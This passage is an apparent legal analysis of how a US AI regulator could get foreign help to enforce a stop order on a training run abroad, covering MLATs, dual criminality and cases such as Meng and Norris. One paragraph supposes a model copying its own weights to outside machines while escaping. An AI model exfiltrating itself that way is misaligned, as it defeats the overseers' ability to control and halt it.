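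If the Attorney General brought a civil action, the court could instead try the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, under which courts request evidence from abroad in "civil or commercial matters". Countries disagree about what this phrase covers. Some include almost anything that isn't criminal, while others exclude cases in which a government uses its public powers, such as a claim for a regulatory penalty. A country that took the broad view could supply testimony and documents, but the convention provides no way to stop the chips.

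### Lies, obstruction and other collateral crimes

A company that defies a stop order may commit a separate crime while trying to conceal its defiance. Crimes that arise from how someone responds to an investigation or order are called collateral crimes. They can make an MLAT available even when the defiance itself is only a civil matter.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create many occasions for them. Besides preserving data and confirming that it had obeyed an order, a company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, and the Secretary could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Existing federal criminal law punishes several ways of cheating on these duties:

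| What the company or its staff might do | Existing federal crime | Maximum prison sentence, in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly tell the agency that the run has stopped when it has not | False statement | 5 years |
| Lie about the run in sworn testimony | Perjury | 5 years |
| Delete logs in order to obstruct the agency's investigation | Destruction of records | 20 years |

Suppose the parent's chief executive confirms, five days after the order, that the subsidiary has shut the run down. Two weeks later, an engineer tells the agency that the chips are still running at full load. Federal investigators now suspect the chief executive of making a false statement. The simplest course would be for the FBI and the Justice Department to take over, because an ordinary criminal investigation can use an MLAT without relying on Article 8. They could ask the partner country for the data centre's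 electricity records, the logs from the chips and the testimony of the local engineers.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the run had continued in order to prove that the confirmation was false. The agency must prove the same thing to impose its daily fine. A request about the false confirmation could therefore bring in most of the evidence that the stop order was defied.

This approach depends on the company being dishonest. If the chief executive openly refuses to stop the run, there is no false statement to investigate. If the executive honestly believed a subsidiary's lie and repeated it, the executive did not make a knowingly false statement, although the subsidiary's managers might have committed a crime by causing the false report. A well-advised company that intended to defy the order would probably do so openly or say as little as possible.

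The request also has to stay close to the suspected crime. Electricity records from the weeks after the confirmation are relevant to whether it was true, but the developer's research plans are not, even if the agency wants to know what the model will be able to do. The partner country may ask whether its own law would punish a lie told to a foreign regulator.

Prosecutors could also pursue the parent for criminal contempt if it deliberately defied an injunction. Of the collateral crimes, this is the only one a company could commit by openly continuing to train.

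### What the agency may do with the evidence

A use limitation restricts the purposes for which the requesting state may use the evidence it receives. Older American MLATs often required the requested state's consent before evidence could go into any case other than the one in the request. Article 9 of the EU–US agreement is more generous. The United States may use the evidence:

- in any of its criminal investigations and proceedings;
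- to prevent an immediate and serious threat to its public security;
- in civil or administrative proceedings directly related to a criminal investigation, or to an investigation for which a regulator received help under Article 8;
- for any purpose, if the evidence has already become public through one of these uses or in the proceedings for which the other country sent it;
- for any other purpose, if the requested state consents in advance.

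The permission for related civil and administrative proceedings lets a regulator use the evidence it obtained even if it later decides against a criminal referral. Suppose an agency with power to refer false statements for prosecution receives the data centre's logs under Article 8, then finds that the chief executive made an honest mistake and decides not to seek charges. It can still use the logs to fine the parent for continuing the run. The Council of the European Union reasons that making the agency ask again for permission would be duplicative and slow. The agency must, however, have been contemplating a criminal referral in good faith when it made the request.

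An agency may be tempted to invent a criminal theory in order to collect evidence for a fine. Under Article 3, the agreement gives private persons no right to suppress evidence or impede a request, so a company that suspects this has happened would have to find an argument in domestic law. The partner country could complain and examine the agency's next request more sceptically. An agency that expects to need help repeatedly would have to weigh this risk against the value of a single case.

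The permission to act against an immediate threat could matter for AI. If logs obtained for a false-statement case showed that the model had started copying its own weights to outside machines, the United States could use them at once to justify an emergency order, without asking the partner country. The negotiators were thinking mainly of terrorism, and the Council of the European Union describes evidence that an attack or other national security threat "is about to take place". A model already escaping might meet that description. A forecast that a model will be dangerous when its training ends in 100 days probably would not, because the threat must be immediate as well as serious.

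The agency needs consent for any use outside these permissions. Without it, the agency could not use the logs to help write new safety rules or to decide whether to license an unrelated company. If the logs showed that a rival laboratory in the same building was also ignoring a stop order, prosecutors could use them in a criminal case against the rival. Without consent, the agency could use them in a separate civil case only if they had become public.

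The partner country can add conditions in a particular case if it could not otherwise provide the evidence, such as requiring the agency to keep the data centre's design secret. It may not impose a general restriction merely because American privacy law differs from European law.

These rules vary somewhat between countries. By 2011, the American treaties with Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom contained wording almost identical to Article 9. Under the treaties with France, Poland, Sweden and a dozen other countries, no limit applied unless the country providing the evidence expressly asked for one.

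### Punitive proceedings in Europe

European countries have gone further among themselves. The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters*, signed in 1959, originally covered offences that the requesting country's judicial authorities had jurisdiction to punish. This caused difficulty because countries divide punishment between courts and agencies in different ways. German law, for example, has a large category of minor offence called the *Ordnungswidrigkeit*, for which an administrative authority imposes a fine. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol* (2001) notes that one country may treat serious pollution caused by negligence as a crime while another treats it as an administrative offence.

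The Second Additional Protocol of 2001 brought these cases within the convention. It covers proceedings that an administrative authority brings over acts punishable as "infringements of the rules of law", if the authority's decision may lead to proceedings before a court with jurisdiction "in particular in criminal matters". That court may also hear other kinds of cases. The EU uses the same test in Article 4 of its 2014 directive on the European Investigation Order, which authorities in one EU country use to obtain evidence from another.

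Unlike Article 8, the rule does not require anyone to contemplate a criminal prosecution; the agency's own punitive case is enough. But it does not cover regulation in general. The protocol's drafters wanted to exclude administrative procedures that were not criminal in nature, and they admitted that their wording, borrowed from an earlier European agreement, was "possibly not the clearest". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had called the draft clause "very unclear" and wanted it removed.

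The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase about criminal courts in *Baláž*, a case about a related law on collecting fines across borders. An Austrian authority had fined a Czech lorry driver for a traffic offence, and the Czech courts had to decide whether the independent administrative tribunal that would hear the driver's appeal counted as a criminal court. The Court of Justice's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, argued in *C 60/12 / Opinion* that the phrase has its own meaning in EU law, regardless of national labels. On this view, the test is whether the person receives the fair trial rights that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to anyone facing a criminal charge. In 2013 the judges agreed that the phrase has a single EU meaning and held that it covers any court whose procedure has the essential characteristics of criminal procedure,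 including the Austrian tribunal.

### Whether an AI fine or stop order would fit

Suppose German law let a regulator halt a training run and treated defiance as an administrative offence (*Ordnungswidrigkeit*). A German developer ignores an order to stop and continues training in Iceland. The regulator opens proceedings to fine the developer, which could contest the fine before an ordinary local court under rules close to those of a criminal trial. The 2001 protocol seems to cover this sort of case, so the regulator could ask Iceland for evidence that the run continued.

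The request might not have to go through a justice ministry. Under the Council of Europe's *Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Second Protocol)* (2001), authorities may send requests in punitive administrative cases directly to their counterparts abroad. Countries can make their own arrangements, however. Iceland has declared that such requests must go to its Director of Public Prosecutions, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

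The stop order fits such a treaty less well than the fine does. Its purpose is to prevent harm, and it involves no finding that anyone is guilty of an offence. A developer would normally challenge it in an administrative court, which would decide whether the regulator had acted lawfully. The economic damage might be enormous, and the developer could argue that such a costly order is in effect a punishment. But a regulator seeking Iceland's help would be in the odd position of having to argue, against its own interest, that its order was a punishment. It would do better to rely on the proceedings for the fine.

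The convention and the directive serve the authorities of individual countries, not the European Commission, which can impose fines under the AI Act. Companies challenge those fines in the EU's own courts, which do not try criminal cases. The AI Act gives the Commission its own powers to obtain information, and EU countries must enforce its fines, but joining the 2001 protocol would not by itself bind Iceland to either arrangement.

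An American agency could not use the European rule, because the United States has not joined the convention. Even if it joined, a fine under the AI Kill Switch Act might fail the *Baláž* test. The Secretary would impose the fine after a hearing, and a federal court reviewing it would probably follow civil procedure and give some weight to the agency's findings. The *Baláž* test depends on the procedure the court would use in the case at hand, so the fact that federal courts also try criminal cases might not be enough.

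### The UN corruption convention

The UN Convention against Corruption of 2003 has far more members than any of these European treaties. Its Article 43 obliges countries to cooperate in criminal matters. For civil and administrative matters relating to corruption, they must only consider helping each other, where appropriate and consistent with their own legal systems, so a country that considers a request and declines it has met its obligation.

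Article 43 would help with a stop order only if corruption were involved, for instance if the developer had bribed an inspector to report that the chips were off. Even then, prosecutors could use the convention's stronger provisions on criminal assistance, because bribery is a crime. The article is more useful as a precedent. Its wording requires little of the countries that accept it, so a future AI treaty could copy it fairly easily, but it would not give a regulator much to rely on.

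### Agreements that regulators made for themselves

Regulators in several fields have avoided the limits of criminal treaties by making their own agreements. Securities regulators had a strong reason to do so, because in the early 1980s American investigators had trouble getting Swiss help with insider trading, which was not yet a specific crime in Switzerland. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a global association of market regulators, adopted a multilateral memorandum under which signatories obtain bank and brokerage records for each other. More than 120 authorities have signed. A signatory may not refuse a request merely because the conduct would have been legal in its own country, and the recipient may use the material in civil and administrative cases as well as criminal ones.

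The memorandum is not legally binding, but regulators must show they have the necessary powers before they can sign it. This requirement has led many countries to change their laws. The original version covers the exchange of information. An enhanced version from 2016 adds help with freezing assets, to the extent the signatory's domestic law permits.

Competition authorities have developed another technique, called positive comity. Under a 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Community, either side can ask the authority in the other to act against conduct on that side's territory under that side's competition law. The authority that receives the request may decline. The idea is attractive for an AI regulator because the foreign authority could issue its own order, which would bind the local subsidiary. The foreign country would need a law that allowed it to halt the run.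 A 1994 US statute also permits antitrust agreements under which each side uses compulsory powers to collect evidence for the other, but the United States has made only one, with Australia in 1999.

Two older Council of Europe treaties cover administrative matters more generally. The 1977 treaty covers serving official documents abroad, and the 1978 treaty covers obtaining information and evidence. Few countries have joined either. Under the 1977 treaty, a regulator in one member country could formally deliver a stop order to a company in another. It would then be hard for the company to claim it never received the order, but delivery would not make the order enforceable there.

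Tax authorities have gone furthest in cross-border cooperation. The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which the Council of Europe and the OECD opened for signature in 1988, provides for members to exchange information and collect each other's taxes. Under Article 12, a country can secure a taxpayer's assets for another member without a criminal charge, even while the taxpayer is still contesting the claim. Countries may opt out of the collection duties, and the United States has done so.

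| Instrument | When a regulator can use it | Moves information | Can hold assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US agreement, Article 8 | It is contemplating a criminal prosecution or referral | Yes | Possibly, where the underlying treaty and local law allow it |
| 1959 convention with the 2001 protocol | It is running punitive proceedings that can reach a criminal-type court | Yes | Property can be seized, subject to local law |
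| UN corruption convention, Article 43 | The administrative matter relates to corruption | At the requested state's discretion | At the requested state's discretion |
| Securities regulators' memorandum | It is investigating breaches of securities law | Yes | Only under the enhanced version |
| Antitrust cooperation agreements | It is investigating anticompetitive conduct | Yes, often with limits on confidential material | No, though the other authority may act under its own law |
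| Council of Europe treaties of 1977 and 1978 | It has an administrative matter in a country that has joined | Yes, including service of documents | No |
| Tax assistance convention | It is assessing or collecting tax | Yes | Yes, for tax claims, unless the country has opted out |

A daily penalty for defying a stop order is not a tax, so the tax convention could not be used to collect it. But the convention shows that governments can agree to secure assets for each other's administrative claims when they all have a similar interest in being paid. They are much less certain to have a similar interest in halting one another's training runs, particularly if the partner country earns a lot from hosting the data centre.

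An AI version of the securities memorandum would be a more modest project. If the US agency and a counterpart in the partner country had signed one, the counterpart could inspect the data centre and report whether the chips were running, without anyone having to allege a crime. But the counterpart could use only the powers its own legislature had given it, so the partner country would first need an AI regulator with the right to enter data centres and demand their logs.

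## The requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries

If Congress makes it a crime to defy a stop order, American prosecutors can tell the partner country that they are investigating a criminal matter. The partner country may still require that the same conduct be a crime under its own law, a condition known as dual criminality. The condition comes from extradition, where states have long been reluctant to hand people over for acts they themselves allow. Some states also apply it to legal assistance, so that their police don't search homes and offices over something that is legal where it happens.

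The requirement is met if the facts behind the charge would be an offence "had they occurred in the Requested State", in the words of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties with Belize, India, Ireland, and Liechtenstein* (2002). The names of the offences don't have to match. The UK Home Office, for example, looks at what the suspect allegedly did and does not search for a British offence with the same title. The American crime of wire fraud requires an electronic message, such as an email or a bank transfer, that crosses a state or national border. Britain has no offence of that name, but cheating a bank by email is still a crime there.

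Most requests concern fraud, drugs, theft or violence, which are crimes nearly everywhere. Defying an AI regulator would be a new crime, and at first perhaps only one country would have it.

### How strict the test is

Many treaties do not require dual criminality for most purposes. The *Mutual legal assistance agreement* (2002) of the American Institute in Taiwan, which the United States uses in place of an embassy, provides for help whether or not the conduct would be an offence under the law of the side receiving the request, unless the agreement says otherwise. The US treaty with Canada has a similar clause. If the data centre in the example were in Canada, a Canadian judge could order the subsidiary to produce its logs even if Canada had no law on AI training.

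Other treaties keep the dual criminality test for coercive measures. Under the treaty with Belize, either side may insist on it for searches, seizures and the confiscation of assets, although the Belizean negotiators said their government did not intend to use this right, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The UK Home Office generally requires dual criminality for searches, for freezing and confiscating property, and for production orders, which compel a company or bank to hand over records.

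The Japanese statute, in the University of Nottingham's *Japan Act on International Assistance*, forbids assistance if the act would not be a crime "were it to be committed in Japan", unless a treaty provides otherwise. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America on Mutual Legal Assistance* allows Japan to refuse for lack of dual criminality only if the request requires a court warrant or another compulsory measure. Even then, refusal is optional, and Japan's central authority must first discuss with the United States whether it could help on certain conditions.

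China has broader grounds for refusing assistance, because the US–China agreement of 2000, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, lets either side deny any form of assistance, even a voluntary interview, if the conduct would not be an offence under its own law. The two governments can agree to waive this requirement for a particular offence or category of offences, so they could waive it for defiance of AI stop orders without renegotiating the agreement.

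The strictest treaties, such as the US agreement with Hong Kong as the U.S. Congress printed it in 1997, require refusal if the acts would not have been criminal in the place that receives the request. Hong Kong suspended that agreement in August 2020. At the other extreme, EU countries have dropped the test among themselves for 32 categories of crime, provided the offence carries at least three years in prison in the requesting country. The categories include fraud and computer-related crime, but none clearly covers disobeying a regulator.

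In the example, the dual criminality test would probably apply where prosecutors most need help. A subsidiary that is defying a stop order is unlikely to hand over its logs voluntarily, so prosecutors would need a production order or a search. A local engineer who wants to talk can give a statement to the British police even if the conduct is not a crime in both countries.

### Treaties with places that matter to AI computing

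| Place | General treaty with the United States | Dual criminality |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force since 1996 | Britain generally requires it for coercive measures |
| Canada | In force since 1990 | Not required for gathering evidence; Canadian law requires it before a court enforces a foreign freezing order |
| Japan | In force since 2006 | Japan may refuse compulsory measures without it |
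| China | In force since 2001 | China may refuse any assistance without it |
| India | In force since 2005 | No general requirement |
| Taiwan | Agreement of 2002 between the two sides' representative offices | No general requirement |
| Malaysia | In force since 2009 | Malaysian law generally requires it |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed in 2022, not in force | Depends on Emirati law |
| Singapore | None; an agreement of 2000 covers drug trafficking | Singaporean law generally requires it for coercive measures |
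| Saudi Arabia | None | Depends on Saudi law |

The United Arab Emirates is an important gap in treaty coverage because American companies are helping to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments signed a treaty in February 2022, but President Joe Biden did not send it to the Senate until 14 January 2025, six days before he left office (U.S. Senate, *Treaty with the United Arab Emirates on Mutual Legal Assistance*, 2025). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties*, a list of pending and past agreements, shows no action on it since.

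Saudi Arabia also wants to host large AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and United Arab Emirates Sign Bilateral Agreement* called the Emirati treaty the first of its kind in the Arabian Peninsula, so Saudi Arabia had no such treaty in 2022. The Senate committee's list does not show one since.

Countries can sometimes get help without a treaty. Malaysia can assist a country with which it has no treaty if the minister responsible for legal affairs issues a special direction, which the minister may refuse to do, according to *International Cooperation*, published by UNAFEI, a UN-affiliated training institute in Japan. Malaysia and Singapore also belong to a Southeast Asian assistance treaty, which the United States has not joined. A Malaysian order held by UNHCR applied that treaty to Singapore from June 2005.

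### Moving the facts to the partner country

Officials in the partner country apply the test by imagining that the conduct took place on their own soil, which lawyers call transposition. This is simple for theft, which is much the same act in the United States and Japan. For violating a stop order, the result depends on how much of the American legal setting the officials transpose along with the conduct.

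If authorities in the requested country treat the acts as if they had happened there, but don't assume a similar stop order, they see a company using its own chips to train a model. That is lawful in almost every country, so the request fails.

If the requested country's authorities also treat the stop order as though their own regulator had issued it, the question is whether their law makes it a crime for a company to keep training in defiance of such an order. In several countries it might. Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disobey a lawful order from a person or body that a statute authorises to give it. The penal codes of India, Malaysia and Singapore, which descend from a code the British drafted for India in the nineteenth century, punish disobedience to a public servant's lawful order in some circumstances, for example where the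 disobedience endangers human life.

Offences like these would give prosecutors an argument even in a country that had never legislated on AI, but the argument has weak points. The Canadian offence does not apply where the law expressly provides another punishment, and a stop-order statute usually would provide one. The Asian offences carry light sentences, and some countries refuse coercive help for minor crimes.

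Britain has no equally broad offence, but it punishes disobeying official orders in particular fields. A health and safety inspector can issue a prohibition notice that halts a dangerous activity, and anyone who ignores the notice can go to prison for up to two years. American prosecutors would describe the conduct broadly, as defying a safety regulator's order to stop something dangerous. The developer's lawyers would reply that the conduct was, more narrowly, training an AI model, which no British inspector had the power to forbid.

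A 1905 Canadian case, *Collins*, supports including the legal setting when imagining that foreign conduct took place in Canada. Justice Lyman Duff of British Columbia had to decide whether Canada could extradite an American lawyer accused of perjury in California. Perjury requires a court and an oath, so a judge who imagined only the lawyer's words being spoken in Canada would find no crime. Duff reasoned that the judge must also imagine the accused's surroundings there, including foreign institutions and the laws that determine people's powers and rights, but not the foreign law that defines the crime. On this approach, a Canadian official would imagine the US agency, its powers and its order in Canada, then apply Canadian criminal law to the disobedience.

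Germany has written a similar idea into its statute on international assistance. An act satisfies the test if it would be an offence under German law after a *sinngemäße Umstellung des Sachverhalts*, roughly an adjustment of the facts to their German equivalents, so that a lie to an American court is treated as a lie to a German court. Extradition requires a crime, but for handing over evidence the adjusted conduct need only be an administrative offence (*Ordnungswidrigkeit*). A German law that punished defiance of a stop order only with an administrative fine might therefore let German authorities send the data centre's logs to the United States.

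### When another country asks the United States

American law could create the same difficulty for an ally. The U.S. Department of Justice tells foreign prosecutors that some kinds of help, including search warrants, may depend on dual criminality. Under a federal statute, a judge may issue a warrant for a foreign investigation only if the conduct would be punishable in the United States by more than a year in prison.

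Suppose Britain made it a crime to defy a stop order, and a British developer ignored one while training a model in Texas. If the AI Kill Switch Act had become law in its present form, defying an American stop order would lead only to civil penalties. The British prosecutors would therefore probably be unable to get a search warrant for the Texas data centre, unless they could also show a crime such as fraud. By choosing civil penalties, Congress would weaken its own regulator's requests abroad and limit the help American judges could give other countries.

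### Export offences and bans on training

The wording of the American offence could matter as much as the partner country's law. If prosecutors charge an unlicensed export, the question is whether a company in the partner country would commit a crime by sending controlled technology abroad without a licence that its own government required. Many US allies make this a crime. Under EU law, national authorities can also tell an exporter that a particular shipment now needs a licence, much as the Commerce Department does with an "is informed" letter.

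The European power is narrower, however, and is aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and a few other dangers. A European court might have trouble finding an equivalent for an American order that covered every foreigner. The partner country would also be the destination of the export, and might not consider it wrong to send technology to its own territory.

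Dual criminality would be harder to establish under the bill from Sanders and Casar, because the crime would be the training itself. A general offence of disobeying official orders in the partner country would not meet the requirement, because there would be no order to disobey. The partner country would need its own ban on training, or at least a rule that made it a crime to train without a licence.

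A request should therefore describe the facts as fully as possible. *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*, a guide for foreign authorities from Japan's Ministry of Justice, warns that officials cannot find dual criminality without detailed facts. They would ask for more information before refusing, but that takes time. If American prosecutors wrote only that "the company violated a stop order", foreign officials would have few facts to assess. If the prosecutors also described deleted logs, false reports and a danger to the public, the officials might recognize a local offence that the prosecutors had not thought of.

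### The Meng case

The best-known recent ruling on how much foreign law to move came from the same Canadian province as *Collins*. In December 2018, police at Vancouver airport arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The United States wanted to try her for fraud. It alleged that in 2013 she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, and that HSBC had relied on this and continued to handle payments that exposed it to penalties under US sanctions.

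Canada did not have equivalent sanctions when it began the extradition case. Under Canadian law, fraud requires that the lie cause a loss or at least a risk of loss. Meng's lawyers argued that if the same conversation had taken place in Canada, the bank would have run no legal risk by dealing with Skycom, so there would have been no fraud. In their view, the United States was using a fraud charge to enforce its sanctions.

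In May 2020 Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes ruled against Meng on this point. She held that a Canadian court could consider the US sanctions as background, because they explained how the alleged lie had put the bank at risk. The essence of the conduct was still fraud, which is a crime in Canada. She reasoned that ignoring the foreign legal background would seriously limit Canada's ability to extradite people for fraud and other economic crimes. She also observed that the sanctions, unlike a law upholding slavery, were not fundamentally contrary to Canadian values.

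In September 2021, before the court had decided the rest of the case, Meng agreed with American prosecutors to defer the charges. The United States withdrew its extradition request, and Meng flew home to China.

*Meng* partly helps a regulator. The court took account of a foreign rule that Canada had chosen not to adopt, so the absence of a Canadian AI regulator would not by itself defeat the regulator's argument. But fraud was already a crime in Canada, and the court needed the sanctions only to explain why the lie was dangerous. The foreign rule matters much more in a stop-order case, because without the order nobody has done anything wrong. The developer's lawyers could argue that their client is in the position Meng would have been in if she had been charged with breaking sanctions.

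Prosecutors could try to make their case more like *Meng*. If the developer had falsely told its bank that the training run was over, and the bank's continued lending exposed it to American penalties, the lie could be fraud in Canada. The stop order would then be background to the fraud, as the sanctions were in *Meng*.

### The Norris case

An English case shows what can happen when a regulatory offence is a crime in only one of the two countries. Ian Norris was the chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British company that made carbon products. American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices with competitors and then of obstructing the investigation by having colleagues prepare a false account of meetings with those competitors and conceal or destroy documents. The United States asked Britain to extradite him on both sets of charges.

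Price-fixing had been a serious crime in the United States for decades, but Britain made it a specific crime only in a 2002 law, after the events in the case. The prosecutors argued that secret price-fixing had always been a conspiracy to defraud, an old offence under English common law. In March 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. It held that price-fixing had not been a crime at the time unless it came with something worse, such as deliberate misrepresentation or violence, so Norris could not be extradited for it.

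The Lords considered all the conduct alleged in the American request, not just the elements of the American offence. This broad approach helps a requesting state whose own offence is narrow or technical. The price-fixing charge still failed the test because even the full facts alleged did not amount to an English crime.

The obstruction charges survived. Norris argued in effect that if price-fixing was lawful, hiding it from investigators could not be criminal. The Lords rejected this because interfering with a criminal investigation was a crime in England too. After further appeals on human rights grounds, Britain extradited Norris in 2010. A jury in Philadelphia found him guilty of conspiring to obstruct justice, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months.

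Defying a stop order resembles the price-fixing charge because it would be a crime created by one country's regulatory policy, and a court elsewhere might well decline to extend an old offence to cover it. If the parent's executives told engineers to delete the logs after a grand jury had begun to investigate, their conduct would resemble the obstruction charges. The argument that the deletion was a crime in both countries would be weaker if it happened during a purely civil audit by the agency, because the English offence of perverting the course of justice covers interference with courts and criminal investigations more clearly than interference with regulators.

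Timing also mattered in *Norris*, because the British law came too late to cover what Norris had done. If the partner country passed a law on stop orders 40 days after the American order, prosecutors could probably rely on it only for training that took place after it passed. If the training run had 100 days left when the American order was issued, the law could still cover the last 60.

*Meng* and *Norris* are extradition cases. Extradition takes away a person's liberty, so courts have reason to examine it more strictly than a request for a company's records. A country that applies a similar conduct test to legal assistance may follow the reasoning in these cases or be more lenient. An official often makes the decision without a published judgment.

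### The Swiss dispute over insider trading

The United States spent years seeking Switzerland's help with a suspected insider trading case when insider trading was not a crime under Swiss law. In October 1981, Kuwait's state oil company agreed to buy Santa Fe International, a California oil-services company, for about $2.5 billion. Shortly before the announcement, buyers had acquired large numbers of Santa Fe shares and options, many of them through Swiss banks. The price jumped, and the buyers made millions of dollars. The SEC suspected insider trading but could not identify the banks' customers, because Swiss law forbade the banks to name them.

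In March 1982 the United States asked for the names under its treaty with Switzerland. Overriding bank secrecy required compulsory measures, which the treaty allowed only if the conduct would also be punishable in Switzerland. Insider trading as such was not punishable there, so the United States relied on the nearest Swiss offence, Article 162 of the Penal Code, which punished people who betrayed business secrets they had a duty to keep.

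The Swiss authorities accepted this at first, but the Federal Supreme Court rejected it in January 1983. Under Article 162, an insider could commit a crime by passing a secret to someone else, but not by simply using it to buy shares. The American request had not shown that anyone had passed the secret on.

The United States made a second request, with more facts suggesting that insiders had tipped off other people. In May 1984, more than two years after the first request, the court allowed the assistance. The alleged scheme had not changed, but the second request described conduct that was a crime under Swiss law.

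To get round the problem, the two governments had meanwhile signed a memorandum of understanding in August 1982, and the Swiss Bankers' Association had drawn up a private agreement among its members. If the SEC was investigating trades made shortly before a takeover or merger, it could submit a request to the association's commission. The bank would report on the trades and freeze the customer's profits. Unless the customer could satisfy the commission that the trades were not insider trading, the commission would send the report to the SEC through the Swiss authorities. Banks asked customers who traded in American securities to agree to this in advance, so that disclosure did not break the secrecy law.

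American courts applied pressure in a separate case in 1981, when a federal judge in New York was ready to impose heavy fines on the Swiss bank Banca della Svizzera Italiana for refusing to identify customers who had traded before another takeover. The bank obtained its customer's consent and disclosed the information.

A Swiss law making insider trading a crime took effect on 1 July 1988, over six years after the first Santa Fe request. The SEC could then use the treaty for ordinary insider-trading cases, so the private agreement was no longer needed.

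A similar sequence could follow an AI stop order, but the delay would do far more harm. The SEC wanted to identify people who had already made their money, so the bank records were still useful in 1984. A regulator that waited two years for a favourable ruling on a 100-day training run would get evidence for a prosecution long after the model was finished.

The bankers' agreement is the more promising precedent. Data centre operators could require customers to consent in advance to the release of computing logs if a recognised AI regulator asked for them. This would not depend on dual criminality, because the customer would have agreed to the disclosure by contract. It would work best where an independent company ran the data centre. In the example, the developer's own subsidiary runs the chips, so there is no outside operator to require this consent.

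The agreement also depended on the banks' need for access to American markets. An operator that bought most of its chips from American suppliers might have a similar reason to cooperate, but one with a secure supply from elsewhere would have less reason to.

### The Singapore server case

A more recent case involves AI hardware. In February 2025 Singapore's police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people in an investigation of computer servers. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had made false statements to suppliers about where the servers would end up, including that the servers would go only to the authorised users.

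The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He put the value of the transactions at about $390 million. The servers might have contained Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow companies to export to China. Singapore had opened its investigation after an anonymous tip, and asked American and Malaysian authorities about the servers' contents and final destination.

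Singapore charged fraud by false representation, a crime under its own Penal Code with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The alleged lie concerned the destination, which mattered to suppliers partly because of American export rules, but Singapore did not charge anyone with breaking those rules. Its government has said that it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take account of them and will act against deception.

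The case resembles *Meng* in that respect, although here Singapore, the country with the servers, brought its own prosecution, so dual criminality did not arise for those charges. It could arise if Singapore asked Malaysia to search a data centre for the servers. Fraud would be a much safer basis for that request than a breach of American export law.

The United States could use this when it licenses chips for export, by requiring foreign buyers to promise their suppliers that they will obey stop orders from an American regulator. In the example, if the subsidiary's managers had made this promise while planning to ignore any order, they might have obtained the chips by fraud under the partner country's own law. The local police could then investigate without deciding whether training an AI model after a foreign order to stop was a crime.

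Prosecutors would have to prove that the managers were lying when they made the promise. If the managers meant it at the time and changed their minds when the order arrived, the supplier would usually have a claim for breach of contract, but there would be no fraud.

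## Why a request can seize or freeze but cannot order a halt

Even if the American request meets the dual criminality test, officials in the partner country still need authority under their own law to do what the United States asks. They can search, seize and freeze, because their own police do so in ordinary criminal cases. An order that a company stop doing something usually comes from a regulator or a civil court, and an MLAT does not normally let a foreign prosecutor use their powers.

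### What each kind of help does to the run

Most of the usual forms of assistance would leave the chips running. An engineer can testify and then go back to work on the model, and a power company can hand over its records without the subsidiary noticing. Data preservation only requires an operator to keep specified data until prosecutors obtain an order to disclose it, so the subsidiary would have to stop deleting old logs but could continue to produce new ones.

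| Assistance | Likely effect on the training run |
|---|---|
| Testimony from staff | None |
| Production of logs, power bills or bank records | None |
| Data preservation | None |
| Search of the premises, with copying of drives | None, or a short interruption |
| Restraint order over the chips | Usually none, as long as the owner doesn't sell or move them |
| Restraint order over bank accounts | None while someone can still pay for electricity |
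| Physical seizure of the chips | The seized chips stop |
| Confiscation | The owner loses the chips for good, but normally only after a court judgment |

A restraint order over the chips typically forbids the owner to sell, hide or export them. British law lets the court make exceptions so that the owner can carry on a business. The subsidiary could therefore probably run frozen chips at full power for the remaining 100 days if it kept them in the building.

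Freezing the subsidiary's money might not stop a large data centre, despite its enormous electricity bills, because courts often release frozen money for necessary expenses. After the United States charged the file-sharing company Megaupload and its founder, Kim Dotcom, New Zealand courts released millions of dollars of restrained funds for Dotcom's legal fees and $170,000 a month for living expenses, according to the Fourth Circuit (2017), a US federal appeals court. Even if a judge refused to release money for electricity because it would keep an alleged crime going, the parent could pay from accounts in another country, or the power company might supply the data centre on credit.

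Physical seizure is therefore the only measure in the table that would reliably stop a chip in time.

### The catch-all clause

Many American treaties end their list of types of assistance with a catch-all clause. A prosecutor might argue that this clause allows a judge to halt a training run because no law in the partner country forbids doing so.

Officials in most legal systems need legal authority to compel a private company to do anything. If no statute lets a judge halt the run in a criminal case, the judge can't do it, even if no statute forbids it. The clause is still useful for help that requires no compulsion, such as an official visiting the data centre with the subsidiary's consent or asking its managers to stop the run. It also covers powers in local law that the negotiators didn't think to list.

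The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on International Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1981) applies a similar limit to Switzerland's own requests. Swiss authorities may not ask another country for help that they could not give under the act.

The best counterargument comes from Article 8 of the 2001 European protocol, which requires countries to follow procedures that the requesting country needs, even unfamiliar ones, unless they conflict with fundamental principles of local law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes this as a new approach, in which countries carry out the action requested and not merely the nearest local equivalent. But all its examples concern how to take evidence, such as warning suspects of their rights or letting a defence lawyer cross-examine a witness. Under this article, a prosecutor could ask the police to record the data centre's meter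 readings in a form that an American court would accept, but an order to switch the chips off would go far beyond taking evidence.

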